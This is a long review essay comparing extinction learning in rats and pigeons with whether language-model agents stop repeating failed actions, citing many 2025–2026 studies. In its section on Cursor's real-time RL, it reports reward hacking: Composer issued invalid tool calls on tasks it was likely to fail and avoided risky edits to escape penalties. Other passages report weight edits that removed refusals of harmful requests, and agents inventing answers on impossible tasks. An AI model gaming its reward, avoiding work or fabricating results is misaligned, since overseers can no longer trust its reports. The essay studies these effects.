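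Animals change far more quickly. *Dopamine and Calcium Dynamics in the Nucleus Accumbens Core during Food Seeking* reports that rats trained to press a lever for food pellets were pressing well below their training level after six sessions without food. *On the role of A2A and D2 receptors* describes rats that pressed a lever for sweetened milk in daily two-hour sessions. After the milk stopped, the researchers continued the sessions for at least ten days and until pressing had stayed below 10 per cent of its earlier level for three consecutive days. A frozen model tested once a day could meet that requirement only by luck, and meeting it would not make a low result more likely the next day.

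A fairer animal comparison might be 1,000 identical pigeons with the same training, each given one session without grain. The thousandth pigeon would start out pecking as fast as the first, but that wouldn't mean pigeons are slow to learn from failure. Each pigeon would slow down during its own session, and whether an agent does anything similar within an episode is a separate question.

The example assumes that nothing carries over by accident. If the agent's half-finished edits are still in the folder next time, the starting conditions differ. The company may also replace the model behind a product without changing its name. Rounding differences between machines can shift the probabilities slightly, but not steadily towards giving up.

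### A rat restored every morning

Suppose an experimenter could reset a rat's brain every night for a year to its exact state before the lever stopped delivering milk. The rat would almost stop pressing by the end of each day, then press as fast as ever the next morning.

Spontaneous recovery normally increases with the length of the rest, whereas the restored rat would be back at full speed after even a short night. A single test of behaviour can't always distinguish the two, because spontaneous recovery is sometimes complete. Quirk (2002), in *Memory for Extinction of Conditioned Fear Is Long-lasting*, taught rats to fear a tone and then extinguished the fear. Ten days later, the rats froze at the tone as much as they had after the original training.

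The difference appeared when Quirk presented the tone without shock again. The rats lost their fear faster than before, so they had kept something from the first extinction, an effect psychologists call savings. The restored rat would show no savings and would need as many unrewarded presses to stop on day 300 as on day 1.

Real experiments have come fairly close to the restored rat. Santini, Muller and Quirk (2001), in *Consolidation of Extinction Learning Involves Transfer from NMDA-Independent to NMDA-Dependent Memory*, paired a tone with a mild foot shock seven times, then two hours later played the tone 20 times without shock. Before this extinction session, some rats received CPP, a drug that blocks a receptor involved in forming lasting memories, and others received salt water. A third group sat in the chamber but heard no tones. Rats given the drug lost their fear during the session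 about as well as those without it. The researchers tested some animals after one day and others after two, and measured freezing at the first two tones as a percentage of freezing at the end of fear training.

| First session | Freezing after one day | Freezing after two days |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction with salt water | 25% | 31% |
| Extinction with the drug | 112% | 33% |
| No extinction | 110% | 97% |

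After one day, the drugged rats were as afraid as rats that had never been through extinction. They also took about as long to lose their fear again as rats going through extinction for the first time. Lebron et al. (2004) describe a similar result in rats with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain. Those rats lost their fear normally within a session but could not recall the extinction the next day.

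The two-day result weakens the comparison. The drugged rats that rested for an extra day remembered extinction almost as well as the others, without further training. Santini and colleagues think that the brain finished storing the memory during the delay, and a second dose on the rest day prevented this. If so, some trace of extinction was already there after one day, when neither the rats' freezing nor the test for saving revealed it. Behaviour alone is therefore weak evidence that an animal has kept nothing. With a language model, an engineer can instead compare the file of weights from before and after a failed episode and check that every number is the same.

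An agent that is as persistent in its thousandth episode as in its first has not shown unusual resistance to extinction. Suppose two rats are restored each day to their trained state, and that in training one received milk for every press and the other for only a quarter of its presses. Neither would start more slowly at the end of the year than at the beginning. The partial-reinforcement extinction effect might still appear within each day, if the second rat kept going longer before it stopped, but the lack of decline across days would not show how reliably either rat had been rewarded. Training may well have set how persistent the agent is, but its persistence stays the same across episodes because its weights are frozen, as would also be true of a model that always gave up after one attempt.

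### Animals keep the original learning too

One reasonable objection is that extinction does not erase what an animal learned, since extinguished behaviour can return. A pigeon that has stopped pecking and a model that has failed 1,000 times both retain what they learned in training, so they may be less different than they seem.

The pigeon and the model have that much in common, but the pigeon has also acquired new learning that suppresses its pecking. The drugged rats could not draw on such learning a day after extinction, and they behaved as if extinction had never happened. A frozen model likewise starts every episode as if its earlier failures had never happened, but unlike the rats, it has no memory of them that could return later.

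A model may have learned in training to stop when its context shows repeated failure. Reading ten error messages might then make it give up, much as returning to the extinction chamber does with a rat. This would affect how long each episode lasts. But the model would have had this tendency before the first of the 1,000 episodes, and failing in all of them would not strengthen it, whereas the rat acquired its tendency from the failures themselves and further sessions can add to it.

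## Systems that carry experience from one episode to the next

An agent that fails the same impossible task 1,000 times gets no closer to giving up if every episode starts from the same text and the same weights. Some systems change the text between episodes by adding a file of notes, and others change the weights by training during use. A company can also change the weights by collecting failed episodes over several months and training a new version on them.

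| | What it stores | Who decides that an outcome was a failure | How long the change lasts | Which copies it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and memory files | Text about earlier episodes | The agent, a user or a program that checks the result | Until someone deletes the text or it no longer fits in the context | Only agents that read the file |
| Training during use | Changed weights, sometimes in a small add-on to the model | A rule or a model that interprets what users do | Until more training alters it or someone restores older weights | One user's copy, or everyone's once the company releases the new weights |
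| Retraining on logs | A new version of the weights | Whoever selects and scores the logs | As long as people use that version or others built on it | Every copy of the new version and none of the old |

### Notes and memory files

An agent blocked by a read-only folder could note in a file that changing the folder requires an administrator. If the software adds this file to the context of the next episode, the agent may ask for help at once instead of retrying. That episode starts from a history that contains both the task and the note, while the weights θ do not change.

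A single note in a saved file can be enough to make an agent give up sooner than it did the day before. This can look like extinction from outside, but the note can have this effect whoever wrote it, and deleting the file undoes the change. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), which proposes a way to learn from users' comments, starts from the same limitation, that a model may improve its answer after reading a complaint but loses the improvement once the complaint leaves the context.

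Carrying text forward can still help a great deal. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a fairly small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four environments, such as a single code repository or a single database. The model made several rounds of 16 attempts at each task, and a program graded them. The reported success rates count only the first round on each task, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks. The model succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time with no record of earlier tasks, and 49.4 per cent with earlier attempts in its context, using the best of the four ways of choosing which attempts to keep.

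The agents that could read their earlier attempts also made shorter attempts and looked up less information about the environment. They succeeded more often, so this isn't evidence that they gave up sooner. They did become careless, however, and often didn't inspect the problem or check the result.

Two of the four selection rules kept only successful attempts, so an agent with a memory could still fail repeatedly at the same kind of task and have no record of those failures. The other two rules kept the best attempt of each round, even if it had failed.

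Half of the rules also discarded the oldest attempts when space ran out. If the discarded text held the only record of a failure, the old behaviour could return after a gap, much as an extinguished response does after a rest. The cause would be different, though, because the record disappears when newer episodes fill the space. An agent that sat idle for a month would lose nothing.

*OLIVIA* (2026) describes a method that falls between keeping notes and training the model. The language model stays frozen, but feedback on each of the agent's actions updates a small layer that scores the available actions. An action that keeps failing can therefore become less likely over a series of related episodes. This resembles the effect of an unrewarded peck on a pigeon more closely than any note does, although the layer only affects the choice among actions already available.

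### Weight updates from live use

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in agents, has trained a commercial model on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a post that Daily Dose of Data Science dates to March 2026, describe the process for Composer, Cursor's own coding model:

1. Cursor gives users the current checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, and collects billions of tokens from their interactions with it.
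2. Software turns what the users did into reward signals.
3. A training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and applies the changes.
4. Cursor tests the new checkpoint to make sure that it hasn't become worse in some unexpected way.
5. If the results are good, the new checkpoint replaces the old one.

The whole cycle takes about five hours. When Cursor compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 per cent more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The post gives no sample sizes or margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable these small changes are.

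A process like this could produce something close to extinction. Suppose earlier training had rewarded Composer for repeatedly rewriting a file until the tests passed, but users kept discarding the results. The rewards would be low, so later checkpoints would probably do it less, and the change would last. But it would come too late for the agent that failed, which finishes its episode with the weights it started with. The next checkpoint also combines results from very many episodes, so one user's failure slightly affects what everyone else gets, whereas one pigeon's unrewarded pecks don't affect the pigeons in neighbouring chambers.

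What Composer learns also depends on which outcomes Cursor counts as failures. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which Composer had issued an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command). Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because the discarded examples brought no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

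In another case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. In both cases, reward taught the model to avoid difficult work rather than persist at it.

Polite users create another difficulty. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated 127 "lives" of up to a year for a very small model. Each day the model attempted 30 tasks, either on a mock shopping site or as a customer-service agent. Each night a program trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the attempts that a judge had accepted, and left the main model unchanged.

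One judge was a separate model that was given the request and the user's reaction but not the result. An early version treated thanks for a failed attempt, such as "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own", as full praise. The next version still counted polite reactions as approval, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night's training.

A third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five lives stayed close to those trained on the true outcomes, but by day 60 they had fallen to the level of a model that judged its own work. The lessons were still accurate, but there were few of them.

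In the customer-service tests, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Training on those attempts makes the failing behaviour more likely, which is the reverse of extinction.

The model learned nothing from a rejected customer-service attempt. On the shopping site, a rejected attempt led to one retry, and if the retry worked, the program trained the model to prefer it to the failed attempt. So behaviour changed mostly because the model learned something else to do, and hardly at all because reward was missing.

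Mirtaheri and colleagues tested GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which withholding reward resembles extinction even less. GRPO compares the reward for each attempt with the average for its round. If all 16 attempts at an impossible task earn zero, each reward equals the average, and the round doesn't change the weights. Withholding every reward, as in extinction, therefore has no effect under GRPO. A failed approach becomes less likely only when another attempt in the same round does better. A method that compares each reward with a learned expectation could behave more like the Rescorla–Wagner rule, because a missing reward would then fall below that expectation.

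GRPO helped where attempts did differ. Combined with the best way of keeping earlier attempts in context, it raised success from 49.4 to 51.6 per cent and restored some of the inspection and checking that the agents had been skipping.

A system that changes its weights during use carries experience forward only if it keeps the changes. Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues let a model with 27 billion weights edit some of its own, as The Rio Times reported in *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. However, each session started from the original weights, so the gains could not accumulate, just as a rat returned to its original state every morning could not build on what it learned the day before.

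### Retraining on logged failures

A company can instead store its users' conversations and train a later version of the model on them. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes such a loop. Users' machines send back records of what the model did, and a program extracts lessons from them. The company then trains those lessons into the weights on its own servers and returns the new model to users, where it produces more records. This differs from Cursor's method partly in timing, but the lessons can also hold much more information than a score.

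*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) derives a training signal from the user's next message. Say a user asks for a bug fix and then complains that the fix broke another function. If the model could see that complaint, it would answer the original request differently. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to give that better answer without the complaint. Training this way on real conversations improved how well a model followed instructions without damaging its other abilities. The researchers wrote in March 2026 that effective methods for learning directly from user interactions were still lacking, so this was not yet a settled technique.

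A pigeon can learn from missing grain that pecking has stopped working. A user's complaint is much more informative, because the user may explain exactly what went wrong and what to do about it. A model trained on that explanation can drop the old behaviour without a long run of failures.

An agent can also drop a behaviour in situations where it would still work. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that one message may call for several changes, each suited only to certain tasks, or for no lasting change. An agent trained on a read-only folder might learn to ask an administrator about folders it could change itself. Animals tend to make the opposite error, since extinction in one chamber may not carry over to another.

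### Does retraining erase the behaviour?

When training makes a behaviour rare, it may have removed whatever in the weights produced that behaviour, or left it there unused. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) distinguished between these possibilities in small networks that learned an artificial language.

The language had a grammar with four levels of rules, much as sentences break down into phrases and phrases into words. In the main experiment, each symbol had six possible expansions. Once a network had learned them all, the researchers continued training it on text that used only three of the six, without penalising the three they had dropped. They then measured how often the network used dropped expansions in its own text, and whether it still understood them in text it was given. They counted a dropped expansion as understood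 if the network treated it as equivalent to a retained one when predicting what came next.

The network's use of the dropped rules fell quickly from about half of all cases to almost none, but its understanding of them lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps before it also declined.

The two declines also depend differently on the learning rate, η, which sets the size of each change to the weights. Training pushes steadily against the use of dropped rules, so after *t* steps the relevant weights have moved by roughly η*t*. No steady push acts on understanding. It wears away because each batch of text nudges the weights slightly at random, and random nudges partly cancel, so the movement grows only as η√*t*. To move a distance *d* therefore takes

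- about *d*/η steps under a steady push, and
- about (*d*/η)² steps under random nudges.

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make suppression take three times as many steps and erasure nine times as many. The researchers tried three learning rates between 0.00003 and 0.0003, and the results followed this pattern.

They also trained one of the networks on the full grammar again. When they did this after suppression but before understanding had declined, the network relearned the upper three levels of rules faster than an untrained network learned them. It relearned the lowest level more slowly, because an untrained network picks up those simple rules almost at once, while the retrained one first had to undo the suppression. When they retrained it after understanding had gone, it learned only the top level faster than an untrained network.

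A network trained on mixed English and French text gave similar results. When Luo and colleagues continued its training on English alone, it could no longer write French well after 100 steps or fewer. It recovered almost immediately if they brought French back at step 100, but if they waited until step 1,000 or later, it needed nearly as much training as a network that had only ever seen English. These networks were tiny by commercial standards, with about 34 million weights. In two larger coding models, which the researchers trained to stop using certain formatting styles, the gap between suppression and erasure appeared only in some cases.

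Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, suppressed a behaviour by a more direct method, and it later returned. In five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, they found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusals of harmful requests, and they edited the weights to remove or weaken it. The average refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 90 to 6 per cent.

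The researchers next trained the edited models on a general collection of questions and answers, of which about 0.1 per cent were refusals. The average refusal rate rose to 61 per cent. The edit lost an average of 69 per cent of its effect across the models, but one model refused as often as it had before the edit, while another kept more than half of the effect.

Training had reversed at most 0.79 per cent of the edit in any model. The models were refusing through a different mechanism, which Glass and colleagues did not identify.

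They also trained the edited models by reinforcement learning, using a separate model that gave harmful answers low scores. The refusal rate stayed at 7 per cent. This may be partly because reinforcement can only strengthen what a model does, and these models rarely refused. But the two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the experiment can't show which restores behaviour better.

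### Resemblances to recovery in animals

The relearning results of Luo and colleagues come closest to the animal findings. Like some animals after extinction, the networks relearned quickly for a while. Relearning took longer the more the researchers had prolonged the training that suppressed the rules, as it can in animals after many extinction trials. However, further training kept making the suppressed rules less probable, which left more to undo and explains the networks' slower relearning without Bouton's account.

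The procedure was still quite different from extinction, because nobody rewarded the network for using a rule and then stopped rewarding it. It was more like moving a pigeon to a chamber with a different key and rewarding it for pecking the new key. The pigeon would lose the habit of pecking the old key, but it would never have pecked that key without getting grain.

The behavioural recovery in Glass and colleagues' title is less like spontaneous recovery than the name suggests. In Pavlov's dogs, the extinguished response returned after only a rest, whereas the edited models started refusing again because their new training data contained refusals. Relearning is a better comparison, and the models needed few examples, which may suggest that they had kept some of their earlier learning. To show that, the researchers would have needed to compare them with a model that had never learned to refuse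 before being trained on the same data.

A model with frozen weights cannot show spontaneous recovery, because its weights do not change during a rest. If a suppressed behaviour returns, someone must have changed the model's input text or the way it runs.

Renewal is more plausible, because changing the text could affect a model as changing the chamber affects a rat. Luo and colleagues tested this by giving a retrained network the first half of a sequence, which often contained dropped rules, and having it generate the rest. It used the retained rules almost exclusively, even though it could still interpret the dropped ones, so nothing like renewal appeared. The researchers also cite studies in which unusual prompts restored suppressed abilities in larger models, so renewal may still occur in some of those. A prompt found by trying many alternatives would be weaker evidence of renewal than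 one that merely restored the original circumstances.

### What a deployed agent can and cannot do

The claim that a deployed agent cannot undergo extinction is correct if the agent's weights are frozen and every episode starts from a clean context. With a notes file, the agent can change its behaviour between episodes, but the change lasts only as long as the text. The claim may not hold with updates of the kind Cursor described, because successive checkpoints can do less of something that users reject, and this change can outlast the text of any conversation. The behaviour then declines across a series of models, and the individual agent that failed has usually finished its work before the decline begins.

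The statement describes how companies usually run their models, and a company could make it false for its own product by continuing to train the model after release. Neural networks can clearly lose a behaviour and keep what produced it. It is less clear whether they do so the way a pigeon does, because Luo and colleagues trained their networks on examples, without rewards, and Glass and colleagues began by editing the weights directly. A closer test would reward an agent for persisting, keep training it after the reward stopped, and measure how fast the persistence declined. Running the test on two agents, one rewarded every time and the other only occasionally, would show whether the partial-reinforcement extinction effect occurs in language models.

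## Persistence within a single episode

An agent with frozen weights can still behave differently after ten failures than after none, because the record of those failures is in the text it uses to compute its next action. A coding agent that now has the message "permission denied" in its context will often do something it would not have done a step earlier. The change ends with the episode, when the software discards the record, unless part of the record is saved elsewhere, such as in a notes file.

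When pecking no longer produces grain, a pigeon pecks less as each session goes on and less from one session to the next. An agent could slow down within an episode without carrying the change into the next one, but a record of failure can make a language model either more or less likely to keep trying. The model may treat ten failed fixes as evidence that the task is impossible and stop, or it may continue the pattern in the text and write an eleventh fix much like the other ten.

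### Failure as evidence

How strongly a run of failures counts against a task depends on how often attempts normally succeed. Suppose that a task is solvable with prior probability *s*, and that each attempt at a solvable task succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. Attempts at an impossible task always fail. A run of *n* failures then has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ if the task is solvable and 1 if it isn't, so by Bayes' rule

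P(solvable | *n* failures) = *s*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [*s*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *s*].

With *s* at 0.95, the probability that the task is solvable falls at very different speeds:

| Failures so far | *p* = 0.9 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 5 | below 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.86 |
| 10 | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

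The odds that the task is solvable start at 19 to 1, and each failure multiplies them by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance that an attempt at a solvable task works. If *p* is 0.9, the task is more likely to be impossible than solvable after two failures, but if *p* is 0.2, reaching that point takes 14.

This resembles the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. An agent that expects most attempts to fail has reason to continue for longer than one that expects the first to succeed. This reasoning is close to the discrimination hypothesis, which holds that sparse reward makes it harder to notice when reward has stopped. But the agent's weights don't change as it fails, and the next episode starts from 0.95 again.

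*p* need not come from a history of reward either. Training may leave a model with some expectation about how often fixes work, and a sentence in the prompt could override it. An agent told that a server rejects four requests in five should retry more often from its very first episode, whereas a pigeon must first receive grain irregularly before it persists. Varying that sentence while keeping the weights fixed could test whether an agent's persistence comes from inference or from a trained habit.

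The calculation gives the beliefs of a perfect reasoner and is not a finding about language models. It also treats all attempts alike, which they seldom are. An agent that reruns the same command on an unchanged system will usually get the same result whether or not the task is solvable, so ten such failures provide little more evidence than one. Fixes that build on earlier error messages, however, may be more likely to succeed with each attempt.

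Some failures are also more informative than others. If a permission error appears in 1 per cent of solvable tasks and in every impossible one, seeing it once lowers the probability that the task is solvable from 0.95 to 0.16, as much as two failures do when *p* is 0.9. In nearly every run of the blocked repair tasks of Chen and colleagues, the agent collected evidence that only outside help could remove the obstacle. A low *p* therefore can't easily explain why a third of those runs continued to the step limit.

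An agent's belief about whether a task is possible isn't enough to determine when it should stop. After two failures, the task is probably impossible if *p* is 0.9 and probably possible if *p* is 0.2, yet the next attempt has a similar chance of success in both cases (14 and 18 per cent, respectively). Whether that attempt is worth making depends on the resources it would use.

### Models that change course after failure

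Language models can learn to make this inference, at least in a small artificial world. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) wrote a text game in which an obstacle, such as a locked chest, blocks the way out of a room. A key normally opens the chest but fails 20 per cent of the time by chance. In 5 per cent of games the rule has changed, so that the key never works and another tool, such as a hammer, does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing". The calculation above, with *s* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.8, puts the probability that the rule has changed at 21 per cent after one failure, 57 per cent after two and 87 per cent after three.

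The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a scripted player that switched tools with exactly these probabilities. Of the probability the models gave to the two tools, the hammer's share was 22 per cent after the key had failed once and 56 per cent after it had failed twice, with the same weights in both cases. When the rule changed in 30 per cent of games instead of 5, the models switched sooner, as they should. Because they had learned from a player that already reasoned correctly, the result shows only that a network can carry out such an inference on the text in its context. Models trained on ordinary text may not do it.

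Reinforcement learning then changed how many failures it took for the models to switch. They earned a reward only if they left the room before a step limit. When one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once the probability that the rule has changed exceeds about 44 per cent, which happens at the second failure. Training reduced how often the models chose the hammer after one failure from 22 to 10 per cent, and increased it after two from 56 to 77 per cent. With the less reliable rule, where a single failure already justifies switching, the rate after one failure rose from 67 to 84 per cent. In each case the models moved toward the better choice, whether that was persisting with the key or switching to the hammer, even though the key had worked in most of the games that earned a reward.

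This happened only if the models already switched fairly often. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues prepared other versions of the training games in which the player usually switched too late. When a timely switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 out of 10 reinforcement-learning runs that compared attempts in small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training made the switch even rarer, because the models kept receiving rewards for using the key and almost never had a chance to win with the hammer. With four to eight times as much training, 15 out of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions.

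Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model persist more with a failing approach if the model seldom changed approach beforehand. However, the game always included a tool that worked, so it tested whether models changed approach, not whether they gave up. The models were also tiny, with at most 85 million weights. In a preliminary test of OLMo-3-7B, a model with 7 billion weights and ordinary pretraining, later training made the model switch more after a failure, but it could not yet play whole games reliably.

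In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) gave larger models a task that psychologists also use with animals. A model chose repeatedly between two options, and the software added each choice and its outcome to the context. For 50 trials, one option gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and then the reward rates swapped without warning. Llama 3.1-70B switched to the option that was now rewarded more often. Centaur, a version of Llama with extra training on people's choices in 160 experiments, shifted only weakly towards that option, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one until the end.

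Centaur was nevertheless better than Llama at predicting the next choice in a simulated learner's records. The two results are consistent because most choices in such records repeat the previous one, so a model that tends to predict a repeat can do fairly well. When the model makes the choices itself, the same tendency keeps it choosing an option that no longer gives rewards.

*Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes a sharper division among models, in a task where the correct responses changed without warning. People and some language models adjusted all their responses after a single error, while other models adjusted slowly. The fast change resembles how animals infer a new latent cause in Gershman and colleagues' account. In both this task and the two-option task, some response still earned reward after the change, whereas in extinction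 none does.

### Do scores in the context work as rewards?

If a program writes a score next to each attempt, the context contains something like a history of reward. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that language models can learn from such a record without any change to their weights. In one experiment, they asked GPT-4.1 to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The model had up to 50 attempts at each puzzle, and the prompt for each one listed all the earlier attempts, with the word "Reward" and a number after each step. (They call each round an episode, but because the record carries over, a round is closer to what this discussion calls an attempt.) The instructions alternated between asking for an answer different from the earlier ones and asking for the best answer in light of the high-scoring ones.

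GPT-4.1 solved 90 per cent of 100 puzzles when its prompt included its earlier attempts and their scores, and 49 per cent when it made independent attempts with no record. A puzzle counted as solved if any attempt was correct. GPT-4.1 produced the scores itself by rating, from 0 to 3, how likely the remaining numbers were to make 24, so the gain did not require an outside judge. Performance dropped without the scores, and also when the prompt kept only the last three attempts.

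Song and colleagues also examined the attention heads of another model, Qwen3-32B. Attention heads determine how much each piece of earlier text affects the next token. In 29 per cent of the heads they examined, attention to an answer rose or fell detectably with its score, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The scores therefore affect the model's internal calculations, though this doesn't establish how much they affect what it writes.

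Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, tested this by showing six models five earlier attempts at each of 60 programming tasks. The attempts came with either their true scores (the share of tests passed), random scores, or reversed scores that marked the best attempts as the worst. This gave 360 pairs of a task and a model. Kwon and colleagues called a pair reward-sensitive if the model did better with true scores than with random scores, with reversed scores and with no earlier attempts.

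Only 14 pairs met this standard. In another 133, seeing earlier attempts helped, but true scores helped no more than at least one set of false scores. In the remaining 213, seeing earlier attempts with their true scores did not help.

The figure of 14 is a crude measure of reward sensitivity, because ties counted against it. If scores had no effect and there were no ties, true scores would still have come out best by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs where earlier attempts helped. Ties must therefore have been common, perhaps because a model solved some tasks every time or never. Such tasks could not have revealed an effect of reward.

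A second experiment is more convincing. Kwon and colleagues let one model, Qwen-3.5-9B, build up its own record over up to 50 attempts, and averaged its results over 40 tasks in each of three collections. The model did better than with independent attempts even when the scores were reversed. Random scores worked about as well as true ones, and leaving the scores out made little difference.

Both groups found that a record of earlier attempts can help, but they disagree about why. Song and colleagues tried setting every score to zero but did not test random or reversed scores, so some of their gain may have come from the attempts themselves. But they also scored each step of a solution, which indicates where it went wrong, while Kwon and colleagues gave each whole program a single number. The models also differed, and Kwon and colleagues did not test any with more than 100 billion weights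 or any trained specifically to learn from scores in their context.

The best evidence for Song and colleagues' view comes from a task that asked a model to reconstruct the abstracts of papers published after its training. Over 200 attempts, its drafts came to contain more of the real wording, while independent attempts soon stopped improving. The model could tell how close a draft was to the unseen text only from the scores. The measure was recall, the share of the real text that a draft covered, and recall can also rise because drafts get longer.

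### When a recorded failure invites a repeat

Kwon and colleagues also measured how often Qwen-3.5-9B repeated a program already in its context. For each programming task, they collected ten earlier programs and had the model write 500 new ones under each condition. They counted a new program as a replay if it had the same structure as an earlier one, apart from superficial differences.

| What the context contained | Replays of any of the ten programs | Replays of the lowest-scoring program |
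|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 16.3% | 0.7% |
| Ten earlier programs without scores | 34.3% | 3.1% |
| Ten programs with true scores | 30.5% | 2.5% |
| Ten programs, all scored zero | 27.6% | 2.3% |
| True scores and an instruction to try something different | 30.2% | 2.4% |
| A written summary in place of the programs | 11.4% | 0.5% |

The first row shows how often the model happened to write the same programs without seeing them. Showing the model the programs doubled that rate. For the worst program, the rate rose more than fourfold, though from a very low level.

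In extinction, each unrewarded peck makes a pigeon slightly less likely to peck again, but putting a failed program in the context made the model more likely to write that program again. True scores changed replays in the direction that reinforcement would, lowering them from 3.1 to 2.5 per cent for the worst program and raising them from 1.8 to 3.0 per cent for the best. But even when every program carried a score of zero, the model replayed them far more often than it wrote them unprompted. A program's position in the list mattered more than its score, since moving the best one to the end raised its replays from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

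Language models probably repeat failed commands because they are good at copying. In ordinary text, a name or phrase that has appeared once is likely to appear again, and a model has to use this pattern to predict text well. Researchers have found components, called induction heads, that match the current words to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of whatever followed it. A failed command gives these components something to copy, regardless of the message that comes after it.

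Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, separated copying from the effect of the error message. An agent's software normally records both a failed tool call and the error it caused. Gumaan compared the probability of the same call before the attempt, after the attempt with its error, and after the attempt with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether it had worked. The change in the log-probability of the failed call is then the sum of two parts:

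total change = effect of having the call in the context + effect of marking it as failed.

Extinction-like behaviour would require the second part to be negative and larger in size than the first. In six small models from four families, tested on simulated office tasks, the second part was slightly positive, perhaps because the error message named the tool again. The first part accounted for 83 per cent of the total. When Gumaan considered four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. The probability of the correct call also rose, though by less, since it shared most of its wording with the failed one.

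The result was similar when the models repaired Python programs, except that the error message did make them slightly less likely to repeat the failed program. The models evidently made some use of the errors, but their tendency to copy had a much larger effect.

If copying causes the repetition, removing the wording of the failed call should help more than adding warnings. When Gumaan replaced the call with a short description of what had gone wrong, 76 per cent of the increase in log-probability disappeared. An instruction not to repeat failed calls had no such effect. Kwon and colleagues found a similar pattern. A written summary brought replays below the level seen with no record, while an instruction to try something different hardly changed them.

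Deleting the failed attempt before trying again led to 2.6 times as many exact repeats as keeping the usual record. The model always wrote its most probable next token, so the same text produced the same call. Like the rat restored to its trained state every morning, the model had nothing to distinguish the second attempt from the first.

These findings may not apply to large commercial agents. Gumaan's models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights, and the effect was weaker in the larger model of each family. A line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion weights, but the estimate is unreliable because leaving out one model at a time gives values from 20 to 79 billion. Gumaan also made the failing calls by altering correct ones, for instance by dropping a required argument. The models would rarely have made most of these mistakes themselves, which helps to explain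 why the probability started as low as 0.06.

Kwon and colleagues measured replay in only one model, on short programming exercises with few sensible solutions. An agent that spends hours on a large code base can vary its attempts in many more ways. It may also write out its reasoning about each failure, which could work like a summary, although the failed commands normally stay in the context as well.

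Copying matters for the comparison with animals, even if it turns out to be weak in large models. An agent may repeat a failed command because the command is in its context, without any training that rewarded persistence. The repetition could also increase as failures accumulate, which neither extinction nor the calculation from *s* and *p* would predict.

### Tasks that no attempt can complete

An agent that recognised an impossible task at the outset would have no failures to respond to. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested how often models recognise such tasks. They took tasks that several strong models had solved and removed the tools that every solution to a given task had used. This left 1,036 tasks. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that about 95 per cent had become impossible.

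Nine models were instructed to judge whether each task was feasible before acting, and to reply with a stop signal if it wasn't. The false-continue rate is the share of impossible tasks that a model attempted anyway. Averaged over four collections of tasks, it ranged from 23.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 73.9 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. Going ahead used two to five times as many tokens as stopping early. Having one model plan the work and another carry it out lowered the rate to 2.6 per cent for the best pair, possibly because a planner has to list the tools it needs before using any.

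Larger models did not always do better. The largest Qwen3.5 model went ahead less often than the smallest, but the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model went ahead more often than the 70-billion-parameter one. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in training, a plausible explanation that they did not test.

The models had to decide before anything had failed, so these rates concern the starting probability *s* in the calculation above. They don't measure how that probability changes as failures accumulate.

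Many of the false continuations may not involve persistence. Cheng and colleagues separately count the impossible tasks that each model completed correctly, and these counts equal the numbers of false continuations for all nine models in all four collections. GPT-5.5, for instance, went ahead with 106 of the 445 tasks in one collection and is also listed as completing 106 correctly. It is unlikely that every model succeeded at every impossible task it went ahead with, so the two counts are probably the same measure under different names. When the researchers inspected 100 of these cases, the model had given an answer without using the required tools in 91. A model that recalls or invents an answer without noticing that a tool is missing hasn't kept trying after failure.

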